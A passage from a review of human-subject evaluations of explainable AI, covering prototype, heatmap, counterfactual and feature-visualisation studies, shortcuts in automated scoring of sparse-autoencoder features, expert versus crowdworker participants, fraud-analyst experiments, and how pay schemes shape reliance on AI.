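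In the *agreement* task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the *distinction* task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and chose the correct answer, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues mostly used photographs of birds and hid the species names so that participants had to use the explanations. The table shows the results for birds.

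| | Agreement: accepted when the model was right | Agreement: accepted when it was wrong | Distinction: correct when the model was right | Distinction: correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |

Participants accepted most wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but the agreement task had no control group, so a general tendency to say yes could also explain the result. They left out a no-explanation control because its participants would have had no useful information without species names. A placebo group shown explanations from other images would have solved that problem.

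The GradCAM results show why a study should test separately whether participants understand the model and whether they can judge its answer. When the model misidentified a bird, participants who saw the heatmaps picked out the model's answer 53.6% of the time, well above chance, but picked out the correct answer only 26.4% of the time, close to chance.

Studies of prototypes can also test whether people see the similarity that the model calculates. Participants' similarity ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores (0.06). The evidence of a mismatch is weaker for ProtoPNet. Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship, but the p-values imply that they compared only about ten points, too few to rule out a moderate one.

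ProtoTree makes up to ten decisions for each image, which participants in the pilot studies found overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues asked participants in the main study to make only the last two. They also removed ProtoPNet's numerical scores. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that hiding these scores and sorting the prototypes by class means that participants no longer follow the model's actual process. Simplifying may be unavoidable with crowdworkers, but the results then apply to the simplified explanation. Kim and colleagues did rule out confusion about decision trees as a cause of participants' low scores on ProtoTree, because participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple tree correctly.

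### Counterfactual against causal explanations

Unlike a counterfactual, a causal explanation gives the reason for the actual output. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) compared the two kinds of explanation using a simulated app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. One group learned that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. A second group learned that he was over the limit because he drank four units. The control group learned only that he was over the limit.

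The 127 participants first made predictions for 40 people and saw the answer and explanation after each one. They then made 40 more predictions without feedback or explanations.

Across both phases, accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with descriptions alone (the control). The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group (p = .003), but the causal group did not differ significantly from either. People given counterfactuals were more satisfied with the explanations and trusted the app more than people given causal explanations, although neither group differed significantly from the control on either rating.

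The advantage of counterfactuals may come from the information they contain rather than from their form. The counterfactual about John gives two facts, that four units put him over the limit and that three would not, while the causal explanation gives only the first. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same information, for example by telling the causal group that John was over the limit because he drank more than three units.

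The test also asked about new people, and participants can predict those outcomes by learning which kinds of people are usually over the limit. Counterfactual simulation would test causal understanding better, as long as the detail being changed, such as whether a person had eaten, separated the real cause from things that usually accompany it.

### Recognising what activates a unit

The same distinction matters for explanations of a network's internal parts. An image classifier contains thousands of *units*, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. The strength of the response is the unit's *activation*. *Feature visualisation* is meant to reveal the pattern by starting with random noise and adjusting the pixels until the image strongly activates the unit. The results are often strange textures. A simpler method is to show the real photographs that activate the unit most.

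Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared real photographs with artificial images generated by feature visualization. Participants studied nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. In the first experiment, ten people were right 92% of the time with real photographs, 82% with artificial images and close to 50% when shown no reference images. A second experiment with 23 people produced the same ranking, and people with experience of CNNs did not do significantly better than those without.

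Borowski and colleagues intended the photographs as a simple baseline, but participants did better with them than with the specialised method. However, participants can do well on this task by recognising similar pictures, without knowing exactly what the unit responds to. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, for example, most photographs that activate it will show whole dogs, so a participant who thinks it responds to dogs will still choose the right picture.

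In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) intervened on images to test whether people understand what causes a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different area. Participants chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. If the photograph showed a dog, for example, someone who thought the unit responded to the whole dog would struggle to choose between a copy with an eye covered and one with an ear covered.

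The ten-point advantage of real photographs disappeared. Crowdworkers were right about 67% of the time with artificial images and scored almost the same with real photographs or a mixture of both. A fourth group did no better with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important area, which should have made the cause obvious. People scored 60% with no reference images, because they could use differences between the patches, some of which covered the main object while others covered empty sky. A rule that always chose the copy with the main object uncovered scored about 63%. The artificial images therefore added about seven points to what people scored without reference images, although the gain would appear to be 17 points if compared with guessing.

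Both experiments used photographs from the extremes of each unit's activation range, which makes the task as easy as possible. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the recognition task again to test 767 units from nine models. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks. With extreme photographs and real reference images, accuracy was around 80%, and newer or larger models were no easier to understand than one from almost a decade earlier. For two of the models, they then used slightly less extreme test photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply with real reference images and almost to chance with artificial ones.

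Most images a unit responds to are ordinary, so a high score on those that produce extreme activations is weak evidence that people understand the unit. Studies of this kind should draw test images from several levels of activation and report accuracy at each level.

### Scoring descriptions without people

Language models have far too many internal features for people to test one by one. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to find the features, then have one language model describe each feature in words and another score the descriptions. In a scoring method called *fuzzing*, the scorer reads a description and short excerpts with some words marked, and judges whether the marked words fit the description. The feature is active in only some of the excerpts.

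*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested whether a scorer could do well while ignoring the description. On Neuronpedia, a public website that stores such features and scores, inactive excerpts averaged 3.6 marks and active ones 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number on inactive excerpts, reached 96.9% accuracy, averaged over active and inactive excerpts, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had scored the descriptions. Another rule, which did not need that number, scored 90.2% on 500 new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

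Chen found a similar flaw in *simulation* scoring, where the scorer predicts how strongly the feature responds to each word or part of a word. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. Neuronpedia centres most excerpts on the strongest response, so a rule that always predicts a response at the middle position scored 0.72 on 49 features. Jev, a commercial model, scored 0.48 using the descriptions.

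Chen then cut new excerpts at random positions. The middle-position rule fell to 0.003, while Jev scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled among the features. Shuffling works here as a placebo does in a study with people. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a description only if

score(real) > *S* and score(shuffled) ≤ *S*,

where *S* is the best score that any rule in a chosen set can get without reading the description.

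Blank descriptions are a less reliable control because they can exaggerate how much a model depends on descriptions. Chen trained a small model to predict responses from descriptions and excerpts. When Chen replaced the descriptions with blanks, the model kept only 12% of its score, but the same kind of model trained without descriptions reached 83% of the full score. The first model had not been trained on blank descriptions, so its score fell mainly because the input was unfamiliar. The same problem can arise when people lose explanations they have practised with, so a no-explanation group should also practise without them.

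Existing scorers do not necessarily use these shortcuts. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items so that the marks no longer revealed the answer, the counting rule did no better than chance, but the score of one widely used language model hardly changed. Chen concludes that the level of a score is weak evidence about a description, but does not claim that published rankings of features are wrong.

### Testing internal features with people

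Even a sound automated score measures how well a language model, rather than a person, can use a description. The sparse-autoencoder audit described earlier also used a language model as the auditor.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a study in which participants used the features directly. The researchers met each participant on a two-hour video call, taught them how sparse autoencoders work, and had them practise on an example model. They used practice questions to check that participants could use the software and read its charts. Participants then had 30 minutes to explore a classifier of news articles and look for links between its features and its errors.

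The researchers left the exploration open so that people could choose their own strategies. This suits an early study of a new tool because it can reveal uses and misunderstandings that the researchers did not anticipate. Testing whether the features help people find errors would require known errors and a comparison group. Researchers could train a news classifier with a planted bias, as Sixt and colleagues did with their animals. One group would see articles sorted by the classifier's output, a second would also see the features with their descriptions, and a third would see the same features with shuffled descriptions. Participants would name the bias and then predict how the classifier's output would change if a feature were switched off. The researchers could check each prediction by switching off that feature.

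## Experts, crowdworkers and simulated participants

Whether crowdworkers can stand in for the intended users depends mainly on what a person must know to use the explanation, and on whether researchers can teach it. In a study of news classifiers, researchers could teach people to use sparse autoencoder features during a two-hour call because the participants already knew how to read a news article, but two hours would not be enough to teach someone to read chest X-rays.

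### When crowdworkers are enough

Crowdworkers suit tasks that need only abilities most people have, such as matching photographs to reference images in Borowski and colleagues' experiment. They also suit tasks that can be taught in minutes, such as recognising Sixt and colleagues' invented animals.

Crowdworkers are a poor choice when using an explanation requires knowledge they lack. Suppose an AI reports a lung lesion, and its heatmap marks a collarbone. A radiologist may see that the AI has mistaken bone for a lesion and reject its answer. A crowdworker sees only a coloured patch, so an experiment on crowdworkers would measure how persuasive the patch is.

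The choice of participants depends partly on whether they could check the explanation against something on the screen. If a heatmap marks a missing part on a circuit board, anyone can compare that spot with a picture of a complete board. But to check an explanation that attributes a fraud warning to the age of the customer's account, people need to know how fraudsters and ordinary customers behave.

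### Expertise in the domain, in AI and in the explanation format

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, distinguish between users' knowledge of the domain, AI and data analysis. Researchers also need to consider whether participants can read the explanation format. A fraud analyst may recognise a stolen card from a few details of a purchase without knowing what a negative SHAP score means.

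These kinds of expertise affect what people want from an explanation. Ziadeh and Knoche report that domain experts rely less on explanations of single predictions, because they can often judge the case from the raw data, and care more about how the model works overall. People with AI expertise ask for details of the model's training and test performance.

If radiologists ignore a heatmap, it may be unhelpful, or they may not know what the colours mean. Researchers can tell these apart by teaching the format and checking that participants understood it. They can check domain knowledge by having participants judge a few cases without the AI. Ziadeh and Knoche criticise studies that rely on self-rated knowledge, and recommend reporting objective indicators such as education, years of experience and certifications.

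The choice of participants may explain some conflicting results on overreliance. Five of the studies that found overreliance used crowdworkers who had no stake in the task. All four studies that found no overreliance used domain experts on tasks from their own field. However, these studies also differed in their tasks and AI systems, and some studies of experts doing realistic work did find overreliance, though the evidence was weaker. To isolate the effect of expertise, an experiment would have to vary expertise while keeping the task and AI system the same.

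### Creating experts and novices

Comparing doctors with students confounds medical knowledge with age, work experience and many other differences. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, addressed this by creating expertise through training. They taught 22 computer science students, but not 22 doctors, to tell male monarch butterflies from females, and taught both groups to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species. They taught neither group to read chest X-rays, so the doctors were the experts on that task. If students with butterfly training behave like doctors looking at X-rays, knowledge is a more likely cause of that behavior than profession.

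In each task, participants saw four images and rated whether they would recommend the model that had classified the images, from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). Each explanation consisted of a highlighted region and a score for its faithfulness to the model. Han and colleagues made up both the regions and the scores, which let them pair a sensible or irrelevant highlight with a very high or very low faithfulness score.

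A sensible highlight raised the rating by 1.0 to 1.8 points among people who knew the distinction, but changed it by at most 0.25 points among those who didn't. An experiment on laypeople would therefore have missed the strongest influence on the doctors' trust, which was whether the highlight made medical sense.

The evidence about faithfulness is weaker. Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on it, but only one of the four comparisons among laypeople was statistically significant. The doctors didn't clearly ignore it either. When the highlight was sensible, a high faithfulness score raised their rating by 0.8 points (p = .0026), although this effect was not significant after a correction for 36 tests. The experiment also measured trust in imaginary models, so it doesn't show whether experts make better decisions with explanations.

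In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) tested each participant on both familiar and unfamiliar digits. Their 96 crowdworkers, all native English speakers, judged whether a neural network had correctly read handwritten digits, some of them the ordinary digits used in English and others from Kannada, a script used in southern India. Participants first saw a standard version of each symbol. Every item came with three similar training images as an explanation. The network was wrong on 9 of the 21 items in each script.

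Participants recognised 77% of the network's errors on familiar digits and 43% on unfamiliar ones. They spent about 15 seconds on each error with both kinds of digit, and their trust in the system did not differ significantly between the two. They also rated the explanations of errors about equally helpful, so the ratings barely reflected how much worse they were at recognising errors on unfamiliar digits.

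Everyone in this experiment saw explanations. It shows that errors are harder to spot in unfamiliar material, but not whether explanations help less there. To test that, researchers need both kinds of participant (or material), with and without explanations. If *B* is the average score, the extra benefit to experts is

[*B*(expert, with) − *B*(expert, without)] − [*B*(lay, with) − *B*(lay, without)].

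### Factory workers, crowdworkers and radiologists

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports all four of these scores for one task. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers each inspected 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI's quality score, and about half also saw a heatmap marking where the AI suspected a defect. On Mechanical Turk, 288 crowdworkers did the same task in the same two conditions. In a separate experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with or without a heatmap.

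The study measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faultless boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. Approving every board would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. The arrows in the table show the change in balanced accuracy from using the AI's score alone to using the score with a heatmap.

| | Factory workers | Crowdworkers | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% → 96.3% | 81.4% → 87.6% | 79.1% → 83.8% |
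| Correct AI outputs accepted (*c*) | 93.5% → 98.6% | 92.9% → 95.2% | 72.4% → 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs accepted (*w*) | 13.6% → 3.1% | 34.2% → 20.9% | 42.3% → 49.2% |
| Balanced accuracy of the AI alone | 95.6% | 95.6% | 82.2% |

The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points for factory workers and 6.3 points for crowdworkers. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4 to 7 points for this 1.4-point difference. The crowdworkers therefore gave a reasonable estimate of how much the heatmaps help, even though their accuracy with heatmaps was no higher than the factory workers' without them.

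That result depends on the task. Senoner and colleagues chose circuit boards for the crowdworkers because all faultless boards of a type look the same, so a beginner can compare each one with the reference picture, whereas healthy chests vary too much for such a comparison. The result also comes from a selected group of crowdworkers. Of the 861 who started the study, which included a third condition without AI, 430 remained after the researchers excluded those who dropped out, failed the tutorial, ran out of time or never marked a board as defective.

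Among factory workers, the heatmaps widened the gap between *c* and *w* from 80 to 96 points, so they helped people tell correct outputs from wrong ones. Among radiologists, the gap grew only from 30 to 33 points, because they accepted more outputs of both kinds with the heatmaps. Senoner and colleagues conclude that heatmaps made experts in general more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but this was true only of the factory workers. The AI made only five errors in each set of images, so the figures for *w* depend heavily on which five.

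The radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps. Their balanced accuracy rose because they raised fewer false alarms, which spares patients unnecessary scans. No group saw placebo heatmaps, so part of this gain could come from the heatmaps making the AI more persuasive.

The factory result is strong evidence that explanations can help professionals do their own job. Including all 56 workers, rather than the 48 left after exclusions, gives a similar gain of 8.1 points. Still, the workers with heatmaps were on average less than a point better than the AI alone, so the heatmaps mainly brought them up to the AI's level.

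### The same fraud analysts in two experiments

Two experiments with professional fraud analysts found much less benefit. The analysts reviewed purchases from an online retailer, whose model gives each purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves purchases with low scores and declines those with high ones, so the analysts mostly see purchases with intermediate scores, for which the model's prediction is uncertain.

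In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave three analysts the details of a purchase, then added the model's score, and finally an explanation from one of three feature attribution methods (LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter). Each explanation listed six features, coloured red if they pushed the score towards fraud and green if they pushed it away.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, using purchases they hadn't seen. They changed several parts of the design to better match the analysts' real work.

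| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of purchases that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Main measure of correct decisions | Accuracy | Revenue lost through wrong decisions |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random features, or irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the time of purchase |
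| Purchases per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with | 500 |

They also asked the same questions about confidence and information quality in every condition and interviewed the analysts afterwards. The next table gives the results. Its last four columns come from Amarasinghe and colleagues.

| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy (Jesus and colleagues) | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Revenue lost | Seconds per purchase |
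|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 62.0% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| The same, with SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| The same, with LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| The same, with random features | – | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
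| The same, with irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

Jesus and colleagues report that adding explanations to the score did not significantly improve analysts' accuracy, and that analysts were most accurate with neither. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this earlier study as finding a statistically significant gain from explanations, and present their own result as a drastic reversal. Combining the earlier study's three explanation conditions gives 58% accuracy, against 51% with the score alone, a difference with a p-value of about .06 if each judgement counts as independent. At most, the earlier study suggests that explanations restored some of the accuracy analysts lost when they saw the score.

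The reversal is clearer for the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and raised it by almost 6 in the second. Reweighting the results for the different share of frauds does not explain this. If only 15% of purchases had been fraudulent and Jesus and colleagues' analysts had kept their error rates on each type of purchase, the score would still have lowered their accuracy, from about 77% with the details alone to about 72%.

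The analysts must therefore have behaved differently, or chance affected at least one of the results. Their expectations may have influenced their decisions. In the first experiment they approved roughly three quarters of the purchases even though half were fraudulent, and that approval rate would make more sense at the fraud rate they knew from work. But the researchers changed several things at once, and the analysts had already taken part in one experiment, so we can't tell from the comparison which change mattered.

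### Measuring money instead of accuracy

The new measure gave different weights to the two kinds of error. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that an approved fraud costs the retailer three times the purchase price, because it loses the item, pays charges and may attract more fraud. A blocked legitimate purchase costs 0.8 times the price. That figure combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much. With these values,

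revenue lost = (0.8 × price of blocked legitimate purchases + 3 × price of approved frauds) ÷ (4 × price of all legitimate purchases).

The 4 in the denominator is the purchase itself plus the expected future business.

When only 15% of purchases are fraudulent, a policy of approving every purchase catches no fraud but is still 85% accurate, which is better than the analysts managed in any condition. If fraudulent and legitimate purchases had the same average price, this policy would lose about 13% of revenue, a worse result than the analysts had in any condition.

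The weights are rough estimates, based partly on conversations with the analysts after the experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues tried other values and report that their findings were stable.

### Could the second experiment have missed a benefit?

None of the explanation methods significantly changed revenue lost or accuracy compared with the score alone. In the second experiment, accuracy for the three methods combined was almost the same as for the score alone, with a margin of error of about four points, so a large gain in accuracy is unlikely.

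The study is much less informative about catching fraud. With 500 purchases and a 15% fraud rate, each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the difference between any two conditions has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The combined catch rate was about 39% with real explanations, ten points lower than with the score alone (95% interval about −23 to +3 points). The data are therefore consistent with serious harm, no effect or a small benefit.

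The order of the conditions makes the results harder to interpret. All the analysts began with the purchase details, then got the score, then the explanations, with SHAP first and the placebos last. Their approval rate rose from 72% to 81% when the score appeared, then to 83% with SHAP and about 86% with the placebos. If they became more willing to approve purchases as the study went on, they would have caught fewer frauds in the later conditions whatever the explanations contained. Assigning purchases to conditions at random doesn't prevent this, but giving each analyst a different order would have helped.

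Explanations also slowed the analysts, by about 16 seconds per purchase with SHAP (p = .01) and 14 with TreeInterpreter (p = .03). These times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated purchase, so one extra escalation per hundred purchases adds six seconds to the average. Escalations rose from 2.2% with the score alone to 3.2% with SHAP, which accounts for six of the 16 seconds, although that rise was not significant. According to the interviews, some analysts had checked the explanations more carefully than they might at work, so the slowdown in daily use could be smaller.

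Three analysts are too few to show how the effect varies between people. One checked the explanations carefully, while another stopped using them when they made no sense. Amarasinghe and colleagues got similar results for speed after adjusting statistically for differences between the analysts. The adjustment accounts for some analysts being faster than others, but it cannot show how a fourth would respond. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that these three were all the analysts available for this work, so the small number matters less for a decision about this team.

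The analysts noticed the difference between real and placebo explanations. They were sure of their decisions 24% of the time with the score alone, and 27% to 36% of the time with real explanations. They were significantly less confident with placebos than with real explanations, and rated the information they were given as much poorer. Yet their decisions were about equally good, so even experts' ability to recognise a bad explanation is weak evidence that they can use a good one.

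The two experiments give no good evidence that these explanations helped the analysts, but they don't rule out that explanations can help with fraud. Feedback might also make a difference, since the analysts regularly learn about their mistakes at work but couldn't in the second experiment.

The factory workers may have benefited when the fraud analysts did not because their tasks differed. A worker can look at the marked part of a board and see the defect, whereas an analyst who learns that a feature raised the risk score still has to decide whether the purchase is fraudulent. The inspection AI was also right on 195 of 200 boards, so following it more often usually made sense, while the fraud model's explanations covered cases where the model was unsure. No experiment here has varied these factors separately, but they show why a result from professionals in one field may not apply to those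 in another.

### Language models as simulated participants

Experts are scarce, so researchers may want to simulate them by giving a language model the same instructions, items and explanations that a person would see and recording its answers. Jesus and colleagues warned in 2021 that simulations of human behaviour often depend on the developers' intuition about a problem and can produce unrealistic results. With a language model, researchers don't have to write rules for the simulated person's behaviour, but they still have to show that the model responds to explanations as people do. Neither the sparse-autoencoder audit nor Lukassen and colleagues' experiment on electricity forecasts included people for comparison.

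Simulated participants may not respond to explanations as people do. People often benefit from an explanation because they are in a hurry or have overlooked something. A language model processes the whole text each time, so highlighting a few words may add little for it, even if it would help a tired analyst. An explanation could also help a model more than it helps people, because the model may use a long list of attribution scores that most people would skip. Telling a model to act as a radiologist with ten years' experience doesn't ensure that it makes the same mistakes as one.

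Treating a thousand runs of a model as a thousand participants would make the results look much more certain than they are. The runs vary because of randomness in how the model generates text, whereas people differ in knowledge, effort and eyesight.

To validate a simulation, researchers should run the same conditions with people and compare the effects of the explanations, not just the average scores. Suppose people score 60% without an explanation, 61% with method A and 70% with method B. A simulation that scores 64% in all three conditions almost matches people's overall average but misses the advantage of method B. One that scores 80%, 81% and 90% is 20 points too high in every condition but gets both effects right. The test should use explanation methods and items that were not used to set up the simulation. Unpublished results are safest, because the model may have been trained on published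 ones.

Some uses don't require a simulation to resemble people. For example, researchers can check whether a language model beats chance when given random explanations. This check might have revealed the cue that Dinu and colleagues suspected in their Airbnb experiment. If the model doesn't beat chance, people might still find a cue it missed. Simulated answers can also expose contradictory instructions or errors in the analysis code, or help researchers compare ways of altering the items, as in Hong and Roth's study.

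When experts are scarce, it is sensible to use simulated participants to find faults in the study, then test the instructions and timing on a few laypeople, and only then run the study with experts. Conclusions about experts should come from the experts' own answers.

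## Pay, attention checks and automated answers

Even well-chosen participants may not read the explanations. Crowdworkers mostly take part in studies to earn money. With a flat fee, someone who accepts every output without reading the explanations earns as much as someone who studies them, and finishes sooner. A study may then find no benefit from explanations that would have helped people who had a reason to use them.

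### What each pay scheme rewards

Suppose participants answer yes or no to 20 cases, with help from a model that is right on 16 of them. A participant who accepts every output gets 16 right, while one who checks each case gets 18 right but spends an extra 20 seconds per case.

| Pay scheme | Accepts every output | Checks each case | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $2 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0 |
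| 10 cents per correct answer | $1.60 | $1.80 | $0.20 |
| $2 for at least 15 correct answers | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0 |
| $2 for at least 17 correct answers | $0 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 10 cents per correct answer, minus 10 cents per error | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Proper scoring rule, up to 10 cents per case | $1.60 | $1.82 | $0.22 |

Under a proper scoring rule, participants expect to earn most by stating the probability they really believe. In this example they state the probability *q* that each output is correct, and earn

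10 cents × [1 − (*q* − *o*)²],

where *o* is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it isn't. This is the Brier rule. If a participant believes the probability is *p*, stating *q* instead lowers their expected pay by 10 cents × (*q* − *p*)², so honesty pays best. The table assumes that the first participant always states 100%, while the second states 90% for outputs that seem right and 10% for those that seem wrong. Someone who checked nothing but stated 80% every time would earn $1.68, so the rule rewards knowing the model's accuracy as well as checking its answers.

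A threshold bonus, paid for reaching a target accuracy, can reward checking the model's answers the most when the target is above the model's own accuracy, and not at all when it isn't. It also gives participants no reason to continue once they have reached the target or can no longer reach it.

Checking all 20 cases takes an extra 6 minutes and 40 seconds. At 10 cents per correct answer, a participant earns 20 cents for that time, or $1.80 an hour. With the penalty, the rate is $3.60 an hour. A participant who could make $12 an hour in another study would earn more by accepting everything and moving on, unless each correct answer paid about 67 cents.

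Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this comparison as a formula. Let *h* be the person's chance of being right, *a* the model's, *r* the reward for a correct answer, *k* the penalty for an error and *e* the cost of the effort. Someone who cares only about pay and effort should work on a case independently when

(*h* − *a*)(*r* + *k*) > *e*.

In the example, *h* − *a* is 0.1 and 20 seconds is worth about 6.7 cents, which again gives 67 cents for *r* + *k*. People may therefore have a good reason to accept the model's output even when they would be more accurate on their own, and a study's pay can cause overreliance.

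Participants also learn from the payment scheme which errors matter, so it should match the rule researchers use to score their decisions. In a fraud study, for example, participants who earn a bonus for overall accuracy would learn to treat approving a fraud and blocking a legitimate purchase as equally bad, although the fraud costs the retailer far more.

### The cost of checking an explanation

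An explanation can make checking easier, which lowers *e*. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five studies with 731 crowdworkers. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation highlighted the AI's path. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the error.

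In the first study, the highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares) but had no measurable effect in small or medium ones. People can solve a small maze almost as quickly as they can check a path through it, so the explanation saves them little work.

The second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right". People relied on wrong suggestions more with the directions than with highlighting, and about as much as with no explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited only the written-directions group for this study and reused the highlighting group from the first. They didn't assign people to the two formats at random, so differences between the groups could explain part of the result.

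An exploratory third study made errors even easier to see by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

In the fourth study, each of the 114 participants worked on large mazes and was paid a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other. Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus, but the highlighted path had a bigger effect (2.47 in the statistical model, compared with 0.93 for the larger bonus). Because participants experienced both rates, the contrast may have made the larger bonus more noticeable than it would be in a study with only one rate.

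The fifth study measured what explanations were worth to people. Participants repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning less for a maze that also had an explanation. The lower payment changed after each choice until the two options seemed about equally attractive. People gave up about 19 more credits (roughly 2 cents) for highlighting than for written directions.

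The first three studies paid a flat $4 for 20 minutes, so people will sometimes use an explanation without a bonus if it saves them enough work. The mazes are a favourable case, though, because a path can prove that an exit is wrong, while a list of SHAP scores can't prove that a fraud warning is wrong.

### Paying people to work independently

Holstein and colleagues tested whether a bonus for independent work would reduce reliance on an AI. They gave 180 crowdworkers five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, but no explanation, then either accepted the answer or chose to classify the image themselves.

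One group earned 6p for any correct answer. A second earned 3p per correct answer, plus another 3p if they had classified the image themselves. A third earned 3p per correct answer, plus another 6p if they had classified the image themselves and the AI's confidence was low. The maximum was £1.80 in every group.

| | No bonus for independence | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
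|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer accepted without independent work | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI usually beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Average number of images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses reduced reliance by a large amount, far more than chance could explain. Holstein and colleagues also conclude that the targeted bonus improved accuracy, but the evidence for that is weak. The overall gain was one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people per group, a difference of that size would normally give a *t* statistic of about 0.5, well below the roughly 2 needed for significance. Holstein and colleagues report 5.04 after giving more weight to participants with more precise scores, but this weighting may have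 made the sample seem much larger than it was. Even the gain on images where people usually beat the AI would normally give a *t* of only about 1.4.

Some participants collected the bonus without doing the work by choosing to classify the image themselves and then entering the AI's answer. Several said they did this for the money. Such answers were most common when every image carried a bonus (45%, compared with 17% without one). These figures overstate the cheating because they also include people who worked honestly and happened to agree with the AI.

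A bonus for independence suits a study of how to pay people who work with AI, but it is a poor choice for a study of whether explanations reduce overreliance, because the bonus itself would reduce it.

### When higher stakes change little

Larger rewards don't always lead to better decisions. In Johnson (2025), *Raising the Stakes*, crowdworkers diagnosed an invented disease in pictures of imaginary animals, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 cases. The low-stakes group could earn a £1.50 bonus, which shrank if their accuracy fell below 75%. The high-stakes group could earn £4.50 but needed 90% accuracy to get the full amount. They also read that the disease was life-threatening.

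Participants in the high-stakes group took longer over each case but were no more accurate. They also accepted significantly more of the AI's wrong diagnoses, although accepting everything would have earned no bonus. Trust in the AI was about the same in both groups. Only 52 participants remained after exclusions. The experiment also changed the bonus, the target and the description of the disease together, so it can't show which of them mattered. The demanding target may have made people doubt their own judgement.

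How often participants are told about the stakes may matter, as well as the amount. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) asked people about small visual details in films and gave them AI advice that was almost always wrong. In the versions with stakes, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for saying they didn't know. Someone who expects to be right less than half the time should therefore decline to answer.

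When the instructions mentioned the stakes only once, people with access to the AI declined 2% of questions, compared with 1% when there were no stakes, a difference that chance could explain. In the next experiment, which reminded people of the stakes before every question, the share rose from 2% to 8%. That experiment also stopped asking participants how confident they were, so the reminder may not explain the whole increase. In both experiments, people with stakes asked for less AI advice and gave more correct answers, so measuring only how often people declined would have missed the effect of the stakes in the first experiment.

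### How researchers choose and report pay

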